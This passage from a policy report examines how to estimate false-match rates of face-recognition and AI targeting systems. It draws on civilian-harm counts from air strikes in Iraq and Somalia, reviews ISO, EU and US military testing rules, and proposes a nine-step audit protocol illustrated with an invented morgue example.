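| Wrong target | The victims' families or neighbours were heard | The building was empty, or the dead passed for militants |

A count of harm covers only the left-hand column, so it reveals little about the false-match rate, which needs the bottom row. Suppose that 15 of the 153 strikes hit the wrong target and that ten of these are among the 31 with reported harm. Halving the number of wrong targets would then lower the share of strikes with reported harm from 20% to 17%. Airwars' data could not show such a small change, even if nothing else had changed.

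The data also depend on correctly identifying who carried out each strike. According to Hiiraan Online, broad criteria for including strikes help hold the United States to account but can lead to counting other forces' strikes as American. If such mistakes were more common in one period than the other, they would distort the comparison.

### Counting on the ground

Official counts of civilian deaths are much lower than Airwars' estimates. In February 2020, Airwars estimated that US action had killed between 71 and 139 civilians in Somalia, while the official count was two (The Intercept, 2020). Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* later raised the estimate to between 91 and 167, while the military had confirmed five. Airwars relies on local reports and includes only those it grades as fair or that the military has confirmed, which come from 37 of the 99 incidents it assessed. Amnesty International's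 *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) found 14 civilian deaths in five strikes, but a rate can't be estimated from these strikes because they were chosen for investigation.

Khan and Gopal (2017), in *The Uncounted*, avoided that problem. They chose three areas near Mosul in northern Iraq and visited the site of every air strike there during the Islamic State's rule, 103 in all, whether or not anyone had complained. They interviewed survivors and neighbours and checked strikes with the US-led coalition. About one strike in five had killed civilians. By the coalition's own count, 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or one in 157. The rate Khan and Gopal found was 31 times as high.

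Chance cannot explain a gap this large. With 21 harmful strikes out of 103, the 95% interval is roughly 14% to 29%, and even 14% is more than 20 times the official rate. The three areas may not represent all of Iraq, and strikes in open country would probably kill fewer civilians. But the official rate was clearly flawed, because the coalition seldom visited the sites and counted mainly deaths that someone had reported and that it could confirm from its own records.

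The survey also came closer to measuring wrong targets than a count of deaths can. In about half of the strikes that killed civilians, Khan and Gopal found no sign of an Islamic State target nearby. That would be about ten of the 103 strikes, in a campaign the coalition described as one of the most precise in military history. The true number could be lower, because some targets may have left no trace by the time the reporters arrived, but mistaken strikes on empty buildings would raise it.

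These strikes took place before Maven reached Iraq, so the survey gives a rough figure for human targeting without Maven. A similar survey of later strikes, with a record of which ones used AI, could test Palantir's claim about protecting civilians. Official figures for such a comparison are becoming harder to obtain. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia by 3 December, and that the command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

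## Testing standards and a protocol for the field

Several technical standards and laws already cover the testing of identification systems. The standards explain how to measure errors but don't set how many are acceptable, and the laws exempt many of the uses where the correct answer is hardest to determine.

### What the current rules require

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes technical standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Its 19795 series covers biometric testing. Part 1, ISO (2021), defines error rates and sets requirements for recording data, reporting results and avoiding bias. Part 6, ISO (2012), covers *operational evaluation*, which means testing a system in actual use, and lists the data that a working system may keep for monitoring. Its annexes include methods for choosing the size of a test and an outline for the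 report.

A tester can meet every requirement in both parts and still find that the software is wrong about half the bodies. The standards help testers check a system against a performance requirement, but someone else has to set that requirement. Part 1 also doesn't cover people who try to deceive the system, which matters to an army whose enemy is trying to hide. Part 6 dates from 2012, before neural networks transformed face recognition. ISO marked both parts for revision in early 2026.

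The European Union's AI Act classifies remote biometric identification, which roughly means identifying people at a distance without their active involvement, as high-risk. Article 9 requires developers to test such a system before they sell it, against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the developer must declare in the instructions. Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this rule for police and border agencies.

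The Act does not give a number for "appropriate". The two-person rule may also protect people less than it seems. If two reviewers each accept 20% of false candidates and their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both. If the same lookalikes fool both reviewers, 20% get through.

These duties do not apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* (2026), a regulation amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that it moved the date for biometric identification and other stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to give companies the necessary technical standards before the rules start.

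Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so an EU army that used one to identify dead soldiers would be exempt. A civilian morgue might be exempt too, because the Act's definition of biometric data depends on the EU's definition of personal data, and EU data protection law does not cover the dead. Lawyers could dispute this, because a photograph supplied by a family may show someone who is still alive.

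### US military rules

The main US rule for weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires realistic testing both for weapons that select targets by themselves and for those that only engage targets an operator has selected. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The directive makes one official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it does not set those thresholds, an error rate, or a level of confidence.

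The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which may include some software that draws up target lists. Software that points out targets to a missile's operator counts as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, but a database that passes names to a separate strike team may not. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system.

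The deputy secretary can waive the senior review that autonomous weapons normally require if there is an urgent military need, but cannot waive the duty to test. A 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to report waivers to Congress, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) applies to AI more broadly and comes closer to what a field test needs. Testers must keep a dataset that represents the conditions of use and that developers never see. They must evaluate the operator together with the software and detect changes in the incoming data. Programme managers must decide what will trigger retesting once the system is in service. Test plans must include metrics such as *precision*, the share of positive results that are correct. One minus precision is the share of hits that are false.

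The manual does not explain how to find the right answers once a system is in the field. It also lists accuracy as a metric, defined as the percentage of correct classifications. In the invented morgue, software that never reported a match would score almost 100% on this metric. The manual does not cover generative AI, although the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration now calls the Defense Department, plans to use AI agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

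That plan, a January strategy memo, lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate and lets a board waive requirements that are not in statute. It also calls for new models to reach troops within 30 days of public release, and each of these updates would need a new test.

On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon in *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new text by early December. Congress may act instead. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a Senate committee approved a defence bill that would write testing criteria into law, require records of how systems select targets, and create a collection of reports on failures and near misses. The House version is less specific, and Liang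 considered the Senate text's prospects uncertain. The Pentagon's budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds.

### Nine steps

No rule described here gives a complete method for estimating false matches when nobody knows the right answers. The table assembles one from tests that people have already run. The combination is a proposal, as are the parts marked "proposed".

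| Step | What staff do | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the decision | Record what a match will lead to, the software version, the threshold and the gallery size | The Metropolitan Police's deployment records; PCAST's rule that testers fix the design in advance |
| 2. Test before use | Use faces the developer has not seen, in the same mix of quality, sex, age and region as in the field | Department of Defense for withheld data; Grother and colleagues for galleries built to resemble real ones |
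| 3. Report the FMR by image quality | Give the counts and a 95% upper bound for each class at the field threshold | PCAST for the bound; Fogliato and colleagues for pairs that share people; the split by class is proposed |
| 4. Count refusals | Record every image the software rejects | Michalski and colleagues |
| 5. Plant known cases | Put decoys in a copy of the gallery and hidden test cases in the reviewers' queue | Elias and Gygi for decoys; the Houston laboratory for hidden cases; decoys in face searches are proposed |
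| 6. Audit at random | Draw hits and non-hits by lot within score bands, and check them by an independent method | De Groot and colleagues for correcting unequal checking; the score bands are proposed |
| 7. Test machine and reviewer together | Measure errors in the final name as well as in the software's output | Edakoth and colleagues; White and colleagues |
| 8. Set a limit | Choose the error rate at which use stops before seeing any results | Department of Defense for retesting triggers; the numerical limit is proposed |
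| 9. Publish the counts | Give numerators and denominators for every rate | PCAST; the Metropolitan Police |

The limit in step 8 depends on the decision in step 1. Suppose the invented morgue wants to release bodies on a match alone and will accept at most 1% false matches. That allows one false match among 140 hits. To be 95% confident that there is at most one, the laboratory would have to test 109 of the hits and find no errors, so it might as well test them all. A small operation therefore cannot collect enough evidence to justify skipping DNA tests.

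If a match only decides which body the laboratory tests next, a false match wastes one test. The morgue could then allow up to 50% of matches to be false, and at that limit the laboratory would run an average of two tests for each person it identifies.

Staff also have to decide what to do when an audit is inconclusive. If the limit is 50%, an audit that estimates the false share at 44%, plus or minus 10 points, does not show whether the true share is above or below it. A morgue that stops only when the whole interval is above the limit would carry on, while one that continues only when the whole interval is below the limit would stop. The first, looser rule is reasonable for leads that DNA tests will check. The stricter rule suits matches that lead to arrests or air strikes, because nobody can fully undo the harm.

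Repeating an audit makes a false alarm more likely. If each weekly audit has a 5% chance of wrongly stopping a system that is within its limit, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks is 64%. Staff should either fix the number of audits in advance or require stronger evidence from each one before stopping the system.

### A completed report

The report below uses the morgue's earlier numbers and some new invented ones. The morgue now has 300 more bodies, whose photographs the software refused. Of the 1,300 bodies the software searched, 20% had good photographs, 40% fair and 40% poor. The 500 decoys are unchanged.

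| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Use of a match | Decides which body the laboratory tests first; no body leaves on a match alone |
| Software | One version and one threshold throughout |
| Test before use | 2 false matches in 19,900 pairs from 200 people; upper bound 1 in 3,200 |
| Refused | 300 of 1,600 bodies (19%) |
| Searched | 1,300 bodies against 500 missing people |
| Hits | 140 of 1,300 bodies |
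| FMR on decoys, good images | 1 in 130,000 comparisons; upper bound 1 in 27,000 |
| FMR on decoys, fair images | 12 in 260,000; upper bound 1 in 13,000 |
| FMR on decoys, poor images | 52 in 260,000; upper bound 1 in 4,000 |
| False share of hits, from decoys | 60 bodies matched a decoy, so about 60 of 140 (43%; range 28% to 58%) |
| False share of hits, from audit | 29 of 49 tested; weighted, 61 of 140 (44%; range 34% to 54%) |
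| Missed matches, from audit | 3 found among 72 bodies without a hit; the system found about 84% of listed people, but possibly only 47% |
| Reviewers | Accepted 8 of 40 planted false matches (20%; upper bound 33%) and 27 of 40 true ones |
| False share after review | About 12 of 66 (18%) |
| Limit | Stop if the audit's whole range is above 50% |
| Decision | Continue, for ordering DNA tests only |

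The report would be misleading if it gave only the overall FMR of one in 10,000, because poor images make up 40% of the searches but produce 52 of the 65 false matches. The morgue could raise the threshold for those images alone, which would remove many false matches but also miss more people with damaged faces.

The decoy and audit estimates agree here, which is a useful check because the two methods can fail for different reasons. If the decoys had given a false share of 10% and the audit 44%, staff should have suspected the decoys first, because they might not have resembled the missing closely enough.

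The upper bounds should be higher if a few bodies or a few decoys cause most of the matches. The report does not measure how the software would perform on the 300 bodies it rejected, so staff should not lower the quality setting to get more matches without starting a new report.

### The first days of a disaster

A team that starts work two days after a flood cannot do all this. The minimum should consist of whatever is impossible to do later:

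- Write down the software version, the threshold and what a match will lead to.
- Treat every match as a lead, and take a tissue sample, photographs and a file number before any body leaves.
- Keep every search image, refusal, candidate list and score, along with the choice that the family or reviewer made.
- Mark bodies for the audit by lot as they arrive, whatever their condition, and do the same for hits.

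Staff can do the rest when they have time. Nepal's first DNA matches took about 100 days, and an audit there could have waited that long, but a family can cremate a body within hours.

The minimum protocol can include decoys if someone prepares them beforehand. A disaster agency could collect family photographs from several thousand consenting volunteers in every region. After a flood, it would pick the volunteers who resemble the missing and phone them to confirm that they are alive. It could then add their photographs to a copy of the gallery and search it to estimate the false share that same day, months before the laboratory could.

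Because police forces, border agencies and armies run their systems for years, they should follow all nine steps and repeat the test whenever the software, threshold or cameras change. Recordings like those of Britain's National Physical Laboratory would make testing easier. However, showing that the software falsely flags at most one person in 1,000 requires testing about 3,000 different volunteers without a false alert, seven times as many as the laboratory recruited.

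### Cost and secrecy

Audits need the same laboratories as grieving families. The invented audit needs 121 DNA profiles. Nepal's laboratories had 3,685 samples to process in early October, so an audit of that size would have added at most about 3% to their load. The actual increase would be smaller, because most of the bodies are unidentified and would need testing anyway. The main extra work is to sample the bodies that relatives have already recognised and to compare bodies without a hit with every family. A small police force could not afford to recruit 3,000 volunteers, but forces that use the same software could share one collection if their cameras and populations are similar.

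Armies have a stronger case for secrecy than morgues do, because an enemy who learns that a system fails in snow can move when it snows. That justifies withholding the error rates for each condition, but not the total numbers of matches checked and found wrong. The Metropolitan Police publish their threshold and their false alerts, although wanted people can read them too. An army could give the detailed rates to cleared inspectors or to the congressional committees that already receive waiver reports. Without the totals, the public could not test claims such as Palantir's that Maven protects civilians.

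### Urgency and the harm of identifying nobody

The January strategy memo states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". This can be true of a weapon that defends a base against incoming missiles, since people inside could die while waiting for a perfect test. Directive 3000.09 already exempts such supervised defences from senior review, but still requires tests. It also states that minimizing failures does not mean never engaging a target.

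Most of the protocol does not slow a system down, because logging, decoys and audits run alongside the live work. The test before use does cause a delay, but the test matters more as the system gets faster. If Maven supported 1,000 targeting decisions an hour and 2% were wrong, there would be 20 errors an hour. Staff who properly checked 20 randomly chosen decisions an hour would find about one error every two and a half hours. They would learn of the problem within a day, whereas without checks they might never learn of it.

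Stopping a system can also do harm. If the morgue switches off its software, families go back to looking through hundreds of photographs. In Bali, nine of the 18 identifications that families made by sight were wrong. The morgue should therefore test identification by sight in the same way, with a random sample of bodies that relatives recognised unaided, and stop using the software only if identification by sight is better.

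A missed match is usually easier to repair than a false one, because the laboratory can still identify a body in a numbered grave but not one that the wrong family has cremated. The acceptable number of false matches therefore depends on whether a reliable check follows. Suppose a strict threshold in the invented morgue gives 60 correct matches and about one false one, while the looser threshold gives 80 correct and 60 false. If the morgue confirms every match with a DNA test, the looser threshold identifies 20 more people but requires about 59 more tests on false matches, which is probably worthwhile. If the morgue releases bodies on the match alone, the looser threshold gives 20 more families the right body and about 59 more the wrong one.
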